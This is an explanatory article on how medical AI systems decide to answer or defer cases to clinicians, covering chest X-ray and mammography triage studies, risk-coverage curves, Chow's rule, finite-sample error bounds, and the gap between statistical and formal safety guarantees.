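# Selective classification and deferral rules in medical AI, and how they differ from safety guarantees

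## What does it mean for a medical AI to classify, defer or abstain?

In selective classification, a predictive model answers some cases and abstains on others. In medicine, the cases are scans, test results or patients' questions, and those the model does not answer usually go to a clinician. Engineers developed the idea in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. It has become a practical matter for hospitals because companies now sell software that reports certain medical images without a human reader.

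Oxipit's ChestLink, for example, examines adult chest X-rays for signs of disease. If it finds none, it issues and signs off a normal report, and no radiologist reads the X-ray. It sends every other X-ray to the radiologists' worklist with the suspected findings marked, according to *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, a catalogue page from Sectra, the imaging company that now owns Oxipit. ChestLink holds a European Class IIb certificate for this autonomous use (AuntMinnie, *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*). British hospitals cannot use it this way because UK radiation rules require a human to sign each report (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*).

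British hospitals have tested the idea in a silent trial, in which software processed real patients' films while their care went on as usual. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran another commercial product, Annalise CXR Enterprise, on 63,083 adult chest X-rays from five NHS hospital sites over 12 months. It classified 12,422 films (20%) as normal and 50,661 (80%) as abnormal. If the hospitals had accepted the normal classifications and sent everything else to radiologists, the radiologists would have had a fifth fewer films to read, and patients' safety would have depended on how many of the films classified as normal were actually abnormal.

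### Classify, abstain, defer

A system **classifies** a case when it issues its own label or recommendation, as ChestLink does when it reports a film as normal. A system **abstains** when it withholds its answer, whatever happens to the case next. It **defers** when it passes the case to a named person or workflow for a decision, as ChestLink does when it sends a film to the worklist.

Unlike abstention, deferral specifies who decides next. A chatbot that declines to comment on a photograph of a rash, and does nothing more, has abstained. The patient may then call a doctor or do nothing, and an evaluator cannot count the result. With deferral, every case ends in a decision, so an evaluator can calculate the total error, which is the error rate across the cases the system answers and those clinicians decide. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*,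 Konuk, Welch and colleagues' main criticism of how researchers usually test selective classification is that the test leaves out what happens to the cases on which the model abstained.

The named destination also has to be able to review the case promptly. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK were waiting more than 30 days for a report. If a system defers an X-ray to such a queue, the patient is no better off for that month than if the system had simply abstained.

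A system may also defer a case for reasons other than uncertainty. ChestLink may give only the answer "normal" without a radiologist, so it refers films with obvious pneumonia as well as films with middling scores.

### Counting the errors

**Coverage** is the share of cases on which the system gives an answer. **Selective risk** is the error rate among those cases. Doctors more often meet four older measures from diagnostic testing:

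- **Sensitivity** is the share of truly abnormal films that the system flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of truly normal films that it calls normal.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged films that are truly abnormal.
- **Negative predictive value** is the share of films called normal that are truly normal.

Storey and colleagues report a sensitivity of 97%, a specificity of 35%, a positive predictive value of 57% and a negative predictive value of 94%. The software caught nearly all the abnormal films, but it would also have sent about two thirds of the normal ones to a radiologist. For a system whose only answer is "normal", selective risk is 1 minus the negative predictive value, which is 6% here.

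That 6% is around 750 films, most of which were not dangerous misses. When experts reviewed the disagreements between the software and the radiologists' reports, they set aside 412 that came from errors in the automatic labelling of those reports, and found 31 clinically significant misses. The trial's headline miss rate of 0.05% is those 31 divided by all 63,083 films, including the 50,661 that a radiologist would have read anyway. For patients whose films no radiologist would read, the relevant rate is 31 out of the 12,422 films that the software called normal, or 0.25%, which is still small but five times as high.

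What counts as an error also depends partly on convention. Nash and colleagues point out that "normal" has no standard definition for a chest X-ray. They note that the lungs of an elderly patient with long-standing disease may be unchanged for years without being normal by the standard for a healthy 20-year-old. Two hospitals that define "normal" differently could run the same software on the same films and calculate different selective risks.

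A system can do well on sensitivity and badly on selective risk, or the reverse, so readers who know only one of them can draw the wrong conclusion. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays. Two of them are at opposite extremes. In one, Plesner and colleagues ran ChestLink on films from 1,529 patients in the Copenhagen region, with thoracic radiologists setting the reference answer, as AuntMinnie reported. In the other, Subramanian and colleagues tested a different system on about a million films from India. The table compares both with the British trial and treats every film called normal as one the system answers alone.

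| | UK, Storey and colleagues | Denmark, ChestLink | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 63,083 | 1,529 | 1,012,851 |
| Truly abnormal | about 47% | 72% | 0.3% |
| Coverage | 20% | 8.5% | 99.8% |
| Sensitivity | 97% | 99.1% | 66.7% |
| Specificity | 35% | 28% | over 99.9% |
| Selective risk | 6% | 7.7% | 0.1% |

A low selective risk means little unless one knows how common the disease is among the patients. The Danish test has the best sensitivity and the worst selective risk. ChestLink missed only 10 of 1,100 abnormal films, but it cleared only 130 films in all, so those 10 made up 7.7% of its answers. The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal films but had a selective risk of 0.1%, because almost everyone in the sample was healthy. Labelling every film in that sample normal would have been wrong only 0.3% of the time. Vasilev and colleagues rated both studies at high risk of bias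 and reconstructed the Indian counts from published rates, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the effect of prevalence on selective risk does not depend on them.

Coverage is just as easy to misstate. The review lists 28% as the share of films that ChestLink sorted on its own in Denmark, but this counts only the normal films (120 of 429). Coverage across all films was 8.5%.

### The risk-coverage curve

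Most models attach a confidence score to each answer, and somebody chooses how high the score must be for the answer to be accepted. The same model can therefore have many different coverages and selective risks, depending on that choice.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, set this out as a pair of functions. The classifier f gives a label to every case x. The selection function g gives 1 if the system is to answer the case and 0 if it is to output "don't know". Coverage is then the average of g(x) over the population of cases, and selective risk is

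R(f, g) = E[ loss(f(x), y) · g(x) ] / E[ g(x) ],

where y is the true label, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E stands for the average. The numerator counts only the errors that the system actually issues, and the denominator is the coverage. In practice g compares the confidence score with a threshold. Each threshold yields one coverage and one selective risk, and the plot of all these points, with coverage along the bottom and risk up the side, is the **risk-coverage curve**.

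The risk-coverage curve is easiest to read from the right. At 100% coverage the system answers every case, and the curve shows the model's ordinary error rate. Raising the threshold moves the system left along the curve, where it answers fewer cases and, if the score is good, gets a smaller share of them wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, with an error rate of about 6.5% at full coverage. The selective risk was 2.6% at 90% coverage and 0.9% at 79% coverage, where the network left about a fifth of the photographs unclassified.

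Suppose a model reads 1,000 cases and gets 80 wrong, an error rate of 8%. The hospital has it defer the 300 cases where its confidence is lowest, which include 60 of the 80 errors. The model now answers 700 cases and gets 20 wrong, so coverage is 70% and selective risk is 20/700, or 2.9%.

If the hospital had chosen the 300 deferred cases at random, they would have included about 24 errors, leaving 56 among the other 700, and selective risk would have stayed at 8%. A score unrelated to the model's errors therefore gives a flat curve of risk against coverage. A perfect score would have ranked the 80 errors lowest, so the hospital could have deferred only those and had no errors at 92% coverage. The invented model's score falls between these two. The model was right on 240 of the 300 deferred cases, so four fifths of the clinicians' extra reading goes on cases where the model's answer would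 have been enough.

Selective risk generally falls as coverage shrinks, so the curve's lowest point tends to lie at the far left, where the system answers almost nothing. Choosing a coverage level by selective risk alone could therefore lead to never using the model. To avoid this problem, Konuk and colleagues plot total error against coverage. Their curve runs from clinicians deciding every case at the left-hand end to the model deciding every case at the right. Between the ends, total error includes the clinicians' mistakes on deferred cases and the model's mistakes on the rest. In the thousand-case example, total error is still unknown because we have not yet specified how many of the 300 deferred cases the clinicians get wrong.

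### Ranking and calibration

The deferred cases included 60 of the 80 errors because of **ranking**, which is how well an uncertainty score places wrong answers above right ones. **Calibration** is a different property, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers to which it assigns a 90% probability are right.

A model can be well calibrated without its confidence scores separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the invented model gave 92% confidence to each of its 1,000 answers and got 920 right. Its calibration on those cases would be perfect, but the scores would be useless for deciding which cases to defer. Now suppose it gave 99.9% to each right answer and 99% to each wrong one. It would be very overconfident about its errors, but a threshold between 99% and 99.9%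 would separate them perfectly from the right answers.

A risk-coverage curve uses confidence scores only to order cases, which is why Geifman and El-Yaniv require a score to rank cases coherently but not to be a true probability. Developers often recalibrate a finished model by stretching or squeezing its scores. As Rabanser (2025) stresses in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, this cannot improve the ranking if it leaves the scores in the same order. Calibration does matter when a person reads the score or a hospital sets a threshold based on what the score means ("answer only above 95%").

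### Two reasons to hold back

A classifier may abstain because a case is ambiguous or because it is unlike anything in the training data. *A3SOM, abstained explainable semi-supervised neural network based on self-organizing map* (Creux, Zehraoui and colleagues, 2023) describes a separate rule for each situation and applies the classifier to subtypes of breast cancer.

Their ambiguity rule abstains when the two highest class probabilities are close. For example, a faint shadow on a chest X-ray might be a small tumour or two blood vessels crossing. The distance rule, which they also call the novelty rule, abstains when even the highest probability is low, because the case does not seem to belong to any of the model's classes. An example would be a tumour of a subtype that nobody had described when the model was trained.

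Novelty is harder to detect than ambiguity from a model's own output. Many networks end in a step called softmax, which makes the class probabilities add up to one. If the only classes are "normal" and "abnormal", one of them must get at least 50%, however strange the film, and it may well get 99%. The distance rule comes from networks that score each class separately, so all the scores can be low at once. Rabanser notes that the highest softmax probability, the simplest and most common confidence score, tends to be too high on unrecognisable inputs. A threshold that catches ambiguous films may therefore miss unfamiliar ones.

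Ambiguous and unfamiliar films also need different remedies. An ambiguous film may call for a CT scan or a second opinion. A run of unfamiliar films suggests distribution shift, which means that the patients or equipment in use differ from those the system was tuned on. If so, the error rates from its original testing may no longer hold, even for the cases it answers.

### A short history

C. K. Chow introduced the reject option in 1957, in work on character recognition. Chow assigned a penalty to each error and each refusal, and worked out when a machine should decline to name a character. In a second paper, in 1970, Chow described how the error rate falls as the refusal rate rises, an early form of the risk-coverage curve. Chow's rule assumes that the true probabilities of the classes are known, which Creux and colleagues observe is rarely the case in real problems.

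Few hospitals could say how many unnecessary radiologist readings they would accept to avoid one missed cancer. In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener built a theory of selective classification on coverage and risk, which doesn't require such a ratio. Geifman and El-Yaniv extended it to deep neural networks in 2017. They took an already trained network and learned only the selection function, so that a user could specify a tolerable error rate and get a threshold back.

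None of this work considers what happens to a case after the model refuses it. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel addressed this in 2018 with what they called learning to defer, in which the model's training takes account of the person who will receive the deferred cases. Such a model may keep a case that is hard for it if the clinician would probably do worse, and defer an easier one if the clinician excels at it.

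A hospital that bought the hypothetical model could use its score as a risk signal, which helps a reader judge how likely an output is to be wrong, and keep other safeguards in place. The vendor might instead advertise the 2.9% error rate as a safety guarantee, a promise that errors will stay below a stated limit under stated assumptions, even if nobody checks the outputs. Both would be relying on the same result of 20 errors in 700 cases. This raises the question of what anyone can claim about a system that withholds some of its answers.

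## How is a limit on errors turned into a deferral rule?

A hospital can set a deferral threshold in two ways. It can assign a penalty to each kind of error and to each deferral, and have the system choose the action with the lowest expected penalty for each patient. This requires reliable probabilities. Alternatively, the hospital can set the highest error rate it will accept and use past cases to find a threshold that stays within that limit. This method needs only labelled cases, but the result depends heavily on how many cases there are and how many thresholds the hospital tries.

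### Pricing errors and deferrals

Chow priced them. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a deferral costs d. If the model's top label has probability p, the chance of a wrong answer is 1 − p, so answering costs 1 − p on average. Deferring costs d whatever the case. Answering is no dearer than deferring when 1 − p ≤ d, which gives **Chow's rule**:

answer if p ≥ 1 − d; otherwise defer.

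At d = 0.2, the system answers only when the top label's probability, p, is at least 0.8. With two labels, it answers "disease" when the probability of disease is at least 0.8, answers "no disease" when it is at most 0.2, and defers in between. If d is 0.5 or more, it never defers, because the likelier of two labels always has a probability of at least 0.5. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the model only has to put p on the correct side of 0.8, so estimates of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

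In medicine, a missed disease and a false alarm are rarely equally harmful. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to a missed disease, 5 to a false alarm and 1 to a deferral. For a patient whose probability of disease is p, the expected loss is then 100p for answering "no disease" and 5(1 − p) for answering "disease".

| Probability of disease | Cost of "no disease" | Cost of "disease" | Cost of deferring |
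|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 4.98 | 1 |
| 5% | 5 | 4.75 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 90 | 0.5 | 1 |

Answering "no disease" has a lower expected loss than deferring when 100p is below 1, or p is below 0.01. Answering "disease" has a lower expected loss than deferring when 5(1 − p) is below 1, or p is above 0.80. Between 0.01 and 0.80, the system defers. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) derives the two thresholds for losses in general. Each threshold depends on one kind of error, so doubling the loss for a missed disease moves the lower threshold to 0.005 and leaves the upper one unchanged. A system that could not defer would have a single threshold at p = 5/105, or about 0.048, where both answers have an expected loss of about 4.8. If the loss for deferring were higher than that, the system would never defer.

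The deferral cost has to include the clinician's time and the harm from the clinician's own mistakes. Chow's rule uses a fixed cost, whereas rules that model the clinician estimate the cost for each case.

Doctors have had a version of this rule for decades. Pauker and Kassirer described a testing threshold, below which a doctor should rule the disease out without further testing, and a test-treatment threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing first. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* sets out both for tuberculosis. *The threshold model revisited* reports that few clinicians use such thresholds at the bedside. A common explanation is that the original models assume doctors and patients maximise expected utility, which they often do not.

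Chow's rule also depends on accurate probabilities. If a model gives a group of patients a 0.5% chance of disease and 2% of them have it, the rule clears them all, even though clearing a patient costs 2 on average and deferring costs 1. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an alternative based on the ROC curve, which plots the share of diseased cases flagged against the share of healthy cases flagged at every possible threshold. The developer picks the two points on the curve that give the lowest total cost on real cases. This method doesn't need true probabilities, but someone still has to specify the costs.

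### Capping the error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv avoid both. Besides the trained model and the target error rate, their algorithm takes a small allowed chance δ that the promise turns out false, and m held-out cases, meaning labelled cases that played no part in training. It then works as follows:

1. Sort the held-out cases by the model's confidence.
2. Put the threshold at the middle case. Count the n cases at or above it and the k errors among them.
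3. Find b, the highest true error rate that remains plausible after only k errors in n cases.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold so that the model answers more cases. If not, raise it.
5. Repeat within the remaining half of the range, then half of that, for log₂ m rounds (rounded up). Output the last threshold with its b.

Step 3 is the binomial bound. If the true error rate were b, the chance of seeing k errors or fewer in n independent cases would be a sum of binomial terms, and the algorithm solves for the b that makes this chance small:

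Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / log₂ m

The solution is called the Clopper-Pearson upper bound. The allowed failure probability is divided by log₂ m, so each threshold gets only a share of it, because every extra threshold is another opportunity for a lucky result.

The invented model made 20 errors in 700 answered cases, an observed selective risk of 2.9%. The 95% upper bound on its true selective risk is 4.1% if the hospital fixed the threshold beforehand, but 4.9% if the threshold was one of ten that the algorithm tried on 1,000 cases. The vendor can therefore promise an error rate below 5% but not below 4%, and the advertised 2.9% is only the observed rate.

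Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on photographs with δ set at 0.001. For a target of 2% on the ten-class set, the algorithm returned a bound of 1.99%, and the network had a 1.5% error rate on new photographs at 85% coverage. On a harder set with 100 classes, the same target reduced coverage to 21%. A limit on selective risk does not guarantee any minimum coverage. The algorithm also does not always reach its target. If the confidence score ranks cases badly, the bound b can be far from the target, and the guarantee then holds only for b. Geifman and El-Yaniv name medicine as an obvious use, with human experts taking the rejected cases, and leave separate control of false positives and false negatives to future work.

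*ShiftGuard* (2026), which uses the same bound for image classification, assumes that the calibration cases and future cases are independent draws from one population, and that the developers fix the model, the scores and the list of candidate thresholds before they look at the labels. The limit then applies to the error rate in that population. It does not apply to an individual image or a particular batch of cases, and it does not hold under arbitrary distribution shift. The 95% describes the procedure, so about one calibration in 20 may produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit, and the hospital cannot tell from the calibration data whether its own threshold does.

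### What the search costs

In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) applied this kind of bound to heart monitors in intensive care. They used a public set of 5,037 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, and 71% of the alarms were false. Their system keeps each alarm, suppresses it or defers it for review. They wanted at most 5% of the suppressed alarms to be genuine.

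The obvious method is to take the most permissive threshold whose observed error rate is within budget. Over 15 runs on different splits of the data, this method went over the 5% budget on new alarms two thirds of the time. With the binomial bound but no correction for the number of thresholds, it still went over budget in 3 of the 14 runs where a threshold qualified. With the full correction, no qualifying threshold went over budget. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans many thresholds with uncorrected bounds and accordingly claims no overall guarantee.

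The correction requires much more data when the list of candidates is long. Syed and Yasaei began with 885 combinations of two thresholds, one for the probability of a genuine alarm and one for signal quality. With no errors, a single preset rule needs 59 suppressed alarms to support a 5% limit, while a rule chosen from 885 needs 191. In a stricter test, they chose the rule on one set of alarms and checked it on another. With all 885 candidates, the chosen rule passed in 1 of 15 runs. When they also used the first set to shorten the list, it passed in 8. They had 1,555 labelled alarms, and they estimate that the full list would need about 4,000 before every run could support a 5% limit.

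*Learn then Test* (2021), the general framework Syed and Yasaei used, also lets developers avoid the correction by testing thresholds in a preset order and stopping at the first failure. Syed and Yasaei found that starting from the strictest threshold was useless in their study. In 15 of 18 runs, the search stopped at the first step because that threshold suppressed no alarms and so gave no evidence about errors.

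A system can stay within a limit on selective risk and still miss many patients. With a 10% limit, the system suppressed 10,138 alarms across the runs, of which 690 (6.8%) were genuine. Those 690 were 16% of the 4,323 genuine alarms. The limit also applies to the average over all suppressed alarms, so the rate can exceed it in some cases. Under a 5% limit, 2.9% of suppressed alarms were genuine when every signal was present, but 7.5% (16 of 213) were genuine when the monitor had no usable pulse or blood-pressure signal.

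Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, set one limit on errors among the diseased patients who receive an answer and another among the healthy patients who do. The system leaves cases with scores in the middle range undecided. The procedure meets both limits at once with a chosen level of confidence, whatever the quality of the score, but a poor score leaves more cases undecided.

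### SA-ROC: two safe zones and a gray one

Hospitals more often think in predictive values. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, built a method around them called the Safety-Aware ROC, or SA-ROC. The clinician names two targets: a minimum positive predictive value for ruling disease in (α⁺) and a minimum negative predictive value for ruling it out (α⁻). The software then tries every score in a local set of past cases as a threshold and divides the scale into three zones:

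- The **rule-in zone** starts at the lowest threshold at which the cases scoring at or above it have a positive predictive value of at least α⁺.
- The **rule-out zone** ends at the highest threshold at which the cases scoring below it have a negative predictive value of at least α⁻.
- The **gray zone** is everything else, and a clinician must review it.

The AI may act alone in the two outer zones. A hospital can set both targets and accept the resulting workload, or set one target and a maximum workload and have the software find the other target. It can also assign a value to each outcome, including deferral, and have the software search for the pair of thresholds that yields the most value. This last option follows Chow's approach of assigning values to outcomes, but uses counts from past cases instead of probabilities.

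This kind of target applies to the average across a zone. Suppose a rule-out zone with a 99% target contains 1,000 past cases, and 10 of them are cancers. All 10 could be among the 50 cases nearest the boundary, where the risk of cancer would be 20%. Chow's rule with a 1% threshold would defer those 50 cases if the estimated probabilities were right.

Kim and colleagues measure the gray zone by multiplying the share of healthy cases that the system fails to rule out by the share of diseased cases that it fails to rule in. They call the product the Gray Zone Area. It can differ widely between models with similar areas under the ROC curve (AUC), the usual summary of performance. The AUC is the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. Two simulated models, each with an AUC of 0.960, had Gray Zone Areas of 0.709 and 0.344 when both targets were 100%.

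The main test used two commercial mammography systems, both cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and anonymised in the paper. Each scored the same 1,000 screening mammograms from Massachusetts General Hospital, 400 with cancer confirmed by biopsy and 600 that long-term follow-up showed to be benign. System 1 had the higher AUC, 0.928 against 0.882, and left fewer cases in the gray zone for targets below 95%. At 100% the order reversed, with System 1 ruling out 167 cases and System 2 ruling out 290, a difference of 123 (95% confidence interval 87 to 150).

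The reversal can arise because AUC averages over every pair of a cancer and a benign film, while a rule-out zone with a 100% target ends at the lowest-scoring cancer. The zone's size therefore depends on how the system scored one film out of 400. A single cancer with a very low score would shrink System 1's zone and barely change its AUC. Kim and colleagues calculated the confidence interval by resampling the 1,000 films, which only partly accounts for this sensitivity, because resampling can leave out the lowest-scoring cancer but can't produce one that scores lower.

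The two systems differed in coverage at the strictest setting, so it is also odd to call the result a difference in safety. Neither system ruled out a case that was cancer, but System 2 would have saved the radiologists more work. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* (Burns, 2026), a summary from the researchers' own hospital group, nevertheless describes the system with the better metrics as less safe under the strictest requirements.

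### How the radiologists did in each zone

Kim and colleagues also checked the original radiologist's decision on each film. Accuracy was above 98% in the strictest rule-in zone. In the gray zone, both radiologists and AI performed poorly. The radiologists were least accurate in the strictest rule-out zone, where they flagged many benign films as suspicious. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to over-call, which the AI could counterbalance.

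That reading needs some care because each of the strictest zones was set to contain only one kind of case. Radiologists' only possible errors are false alarms in the rule-out zone, which contains no cancers, and misses in the rule-in zone, which contains only cancers. Comparing their accuracy in the two zones therefore means comparing specificity with sensitivity. The AI makes no errors in either zone because the software set the boundaries using the correct answers, which the radiologists did not have.

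AI may still offer a real opportunity to reduce false alarms. In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) analysed what happens when an AI clears some films and a radiologist reads the rest. For a given accuracy of each, the pair does better when their scores agree more on diseased patients and less on healthy ones. If the AI misses only cancers that the radiologist would also have missed, clearing films does not reduce detection. If it clears healthy women whom the radiologist would have recalled, it prevents false alarms. For rule-in, these effects of agreement are reversed. The theory fitted three sets of mammography data. Kim and colleagues' result suggests that clearing films can prevent false alarms, but it can't show whether the AI and the radiologist miss the same cancers, because with a 100% target the sample contains no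 AI misses to compare.

Kim and colleagues list several limitations of their own:

- The 1,000 cases are retrospective, and the zones depend on prevalence.
- Near 100%, the thresholds rest on a few extreme scores, and resampling may not capture how unstable they are.
- Nobody has yet watched clinicians use the zones, and they might trust the "safe" label too much.
- If every hospital picks its own targets, products become hard to compare and regulators have no common standard.
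- The gray zone does not separate films that are ambiguous from films that the model handles badly.
- The method so far covers only two-way decisions.

They suggest that conformal methods could supply the missing finite-sample guarantee. For example, the method in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) caps either the average error per answered case or the total error.

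### What "100%" is worth

System 2 ruled out 290 women and missed no cancers, but its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in 290 cases would be 0.99²⁹⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper limit is therefore about 1%. For System 1, with 167 cases, it is 1.8%. The rule of three approximates this limit as roughly 3/n after n cases without an event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials that report no serious side effects. To support a miss rate below 0.1%, a hospital would need about 3,000 ruled-out cases without a miss.

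Even the 1% has a weak basis. As Tan (2026) notes in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, the shortcut is valid for an acceptance rule fixed in advance, but the SA-ROC software chose the threshold on the same 1,000 cases and put it exactly where the misses would begin. Any model would have had zero misses, even one that assigned scores at random, although a random model would have ruled out only one or two women. The size of the zone, rather than the absence of misses, is therefore evidence about the model. A new cancer from the same population has a 1 in 401 chance of scoring below all 400 in the sample, so the expected number of missed cancers in another 1,000 films like these is about one. Preferring System 2 for its larger zone is another choice made on the same data, and splitting the 5% between the two systems to allow for it raises the limit to 1.3%.

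This kind of optimism also occurs with older medical tests. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* simulated studies that each picked the best cut-off on a depression questionnaire from their own participants. The studies overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants and 1.8 points with 1,000.

### A 99% target can be empty

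Cancers made up 40% of the mammography sample, but they are much rarer in screening. Healthcare in Europe reports a study in which screening detected 6.6 or 6.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations, depending on who read the films. At a rate of 6 per 1,000, a system that calls every woman healthy is correct for 994 of them, which is a negative predictive value of 99.4%. Even a useless AI would therefore meet the requirement if a hospital set α⁻ at 99%, because the whole range of scores would qualify as the rule-out zone, including the scores of the six women with cancer.

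The same target is strict in Kim and colleagues' sample. Ruling out cancer in everyone would give a negative predictive value of only 60%, so the system has to reduce the cancer rate among cleared women from 40% to 1%. An equivalent 40-fold reduction in screening would require a target of 99.985%.

A rule-in target, by contrast, is harder to meet in screening than in the sample, because cancer is rarer in screening. Suppose a threshold flags half of all cancers and 1% of healthy women. Among the 1,000 films in the sample, it would flag 200 cancers and 6 benign films, a positive predictive value of 97%. In screening, it would flag 3 cancers and about 10 healthy women per 1,000, a positive predictive value of 23%.

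Kim and colleagues simulated prevalences between 1% and 40% by keeping the 600 benign films and drawing different numbers of cancers. At 1%, each group has about six cancers. The lowest-scoring cancer of six will usually score higher than the lowest-scoring of 400, so a rule-out zone with a 100% target tends to widen as the disease becomes rarer, even with the same model.

The share of cancers that the system clears is a steadier measure than the negative predictive value. None of the 400 cancers fell in System 2's strictest rule-out zone, so with 95% confidence at most about 0.75% of such cancers would. Among 100,000 screened women with 600 cancers, that would mean at most four or five misses. If healthy women scored as the benign cases in the sample did, the system would clear about 48,000 women, and its negative predictive value would be at least 99.99%. A system that cleared everyone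 would miss all 600 cancers but still have a negative predictive value of 99.4%.

Rava and Gang's limits are of this steadier kind, although they count only the patients who receive an answer. They remain valid when prevalence changes, as long as the distribution of scores stays the same among diseased patients and among healthy ones. They also require a lot of data. To show that fewer than 1% of cancers fall below a preset threshold, a hospital needs 299 cancers with none below it. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that means following up about 50,000 women.

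## How does a risk signal differ from a safety guarantee?

Radiologists who use a model's confidence as a **risk signal** still read the films, and use the confidence to decide which ones need the most care. A **safety guarantee**, such as a hypothetical vendor's promise of an error rate below 5%, lets them stop reading the films that the model classifies rather than defers.

| | Risk signal | Safety guarantee |
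|---|---|---|
| What it states | This answer is more likely to be wrong than most | At most 5% of answers are wrong |
| One patient or an average | One patient's result | The average over everyone who receives an answer |
| What it assumes | Low confidence still goes with error among these patients | New patients come from the same population as the calibration cases, and nobody has changed the model or threshold |
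| What would refute it | Low-confidence answers are wrong no more often than the rest | Well over 5% of answers are wrong although the assumptions hold |
| Other safeguards needed | A reader who acts on it | None, by definition |

The chance of a mistake is higher for a film that barely passed the confidence threshold than for one that passed easily. A doctor who knows only that the overall error rate is limited to 5% may wrongly tell both patients that their chance of a mistake is 5%. The confidence score differs between the two films, so even a rough signal can be more useful for an individual patient than a rigorous guarantee.

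A single missed cancer refutes neither claim. To test the guarantee, clinicians have to check a sample of the films the model answered, which is work the guarantee was supposed to spare them. Suppose they check 200 films and find 20 errors. If the true error rate were 5%, they would find that many less than 1% of the time, so the rate is almost certainly above 5%. The vendor can still reply that the hospital's patients differ from the calibration cases, or that this calibration was among the 1 in 20 that the method allows to fail.

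### Formal guarantees

The vendor's 5% is a statistical guarantee, because it comes from counting errors in past cases. A formal guarantee comes from a mathematical proof. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI, which would build AI systems around such proofs. As *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* summarises the proposal, it has three components:

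- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the outside world.
- A **safety specification** sets out which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** checks that the outputs meet the specification, within stated bounds, according to the world model.

For software that reports normal chest X-rays, the world model would have to describe how each disease looks on films from each machine, how fast a missed tumour grows, and whether a falsely reassured patient comes back when the cough gets worse. The specification would have to define harm and set a limit on it, perhaps that no more than one patient in 10,000 loses the chance of a cure because the software wrongly cleared a film.

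Engineers can prove much narrower properties today. They could prove that the software never issues a normal report when the score is on the wrong side of the threshold, and that it sends every other film to the worklist. Neither proof would show that the score separates healthy lungs from diseased ones. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the same point with the Perseverance rover. Engineers verified that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely on Mars. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in one analysis.

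Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can turn a human body into one. In 2022, researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, and a medical specification would have to cover years. Researchers also lack the necessary measurements. A Google project needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map one millionth of a brain.

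Proponents reply that a world model can be useful without being exact, as long as it is conservative, meaning that the range of outcomes it allows includes what actually happens. For example, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if the model cannot predict the exact temperature. *In Response to Critiques* adds that a monitor can detect readings outside the model's range and hand control to a simpler backup system. It also argues that explicit assumptions are easier to audit than the implicit ones behind ordinary testing. A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that it attacks a stronger claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. Dalrymple and colleagues gave the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and proving this does not require simulating a body.

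How well this reply works in medicine depends on the task, and insulin pumps are a promising case. If physiologists could bound how far one unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar in an hour, engineers might prove that the pump never causes a dangerous low within that hour, for any patient within the bounds. No comparable bound links the pixels of an X-ray to the presence of a tumour. A model that assumed any X-ray might hide a tumour would be conservative and true, but a system that relied on it would have to defer every X-ray.

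One sceptic, commenting on the proponents' reply, calls it "risible" to claim that useful conservative models are feasible, and says that monitoring would be pointless if we had a guarantee. The second objection goes too far, because a proof depends on its assumptions and a monitor can check some of them. Because of that dependence, even a formal guarantee needs another safeguard in practice.

*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aims to produce such proofs with the help of AI agents. ARIA has dropped a planned second phase on systems that combine software with physical processes and is concentrating on cybersecurity, because frontier AI advanced faster than the agency had projected. The programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), mentions medical-device controllers and triage workflows only in a long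 list of possible applications. Any guarantee a hospital can buy soon for a diagnostic system will therefore be statistical.

### Split conformal prediction with 99 cases

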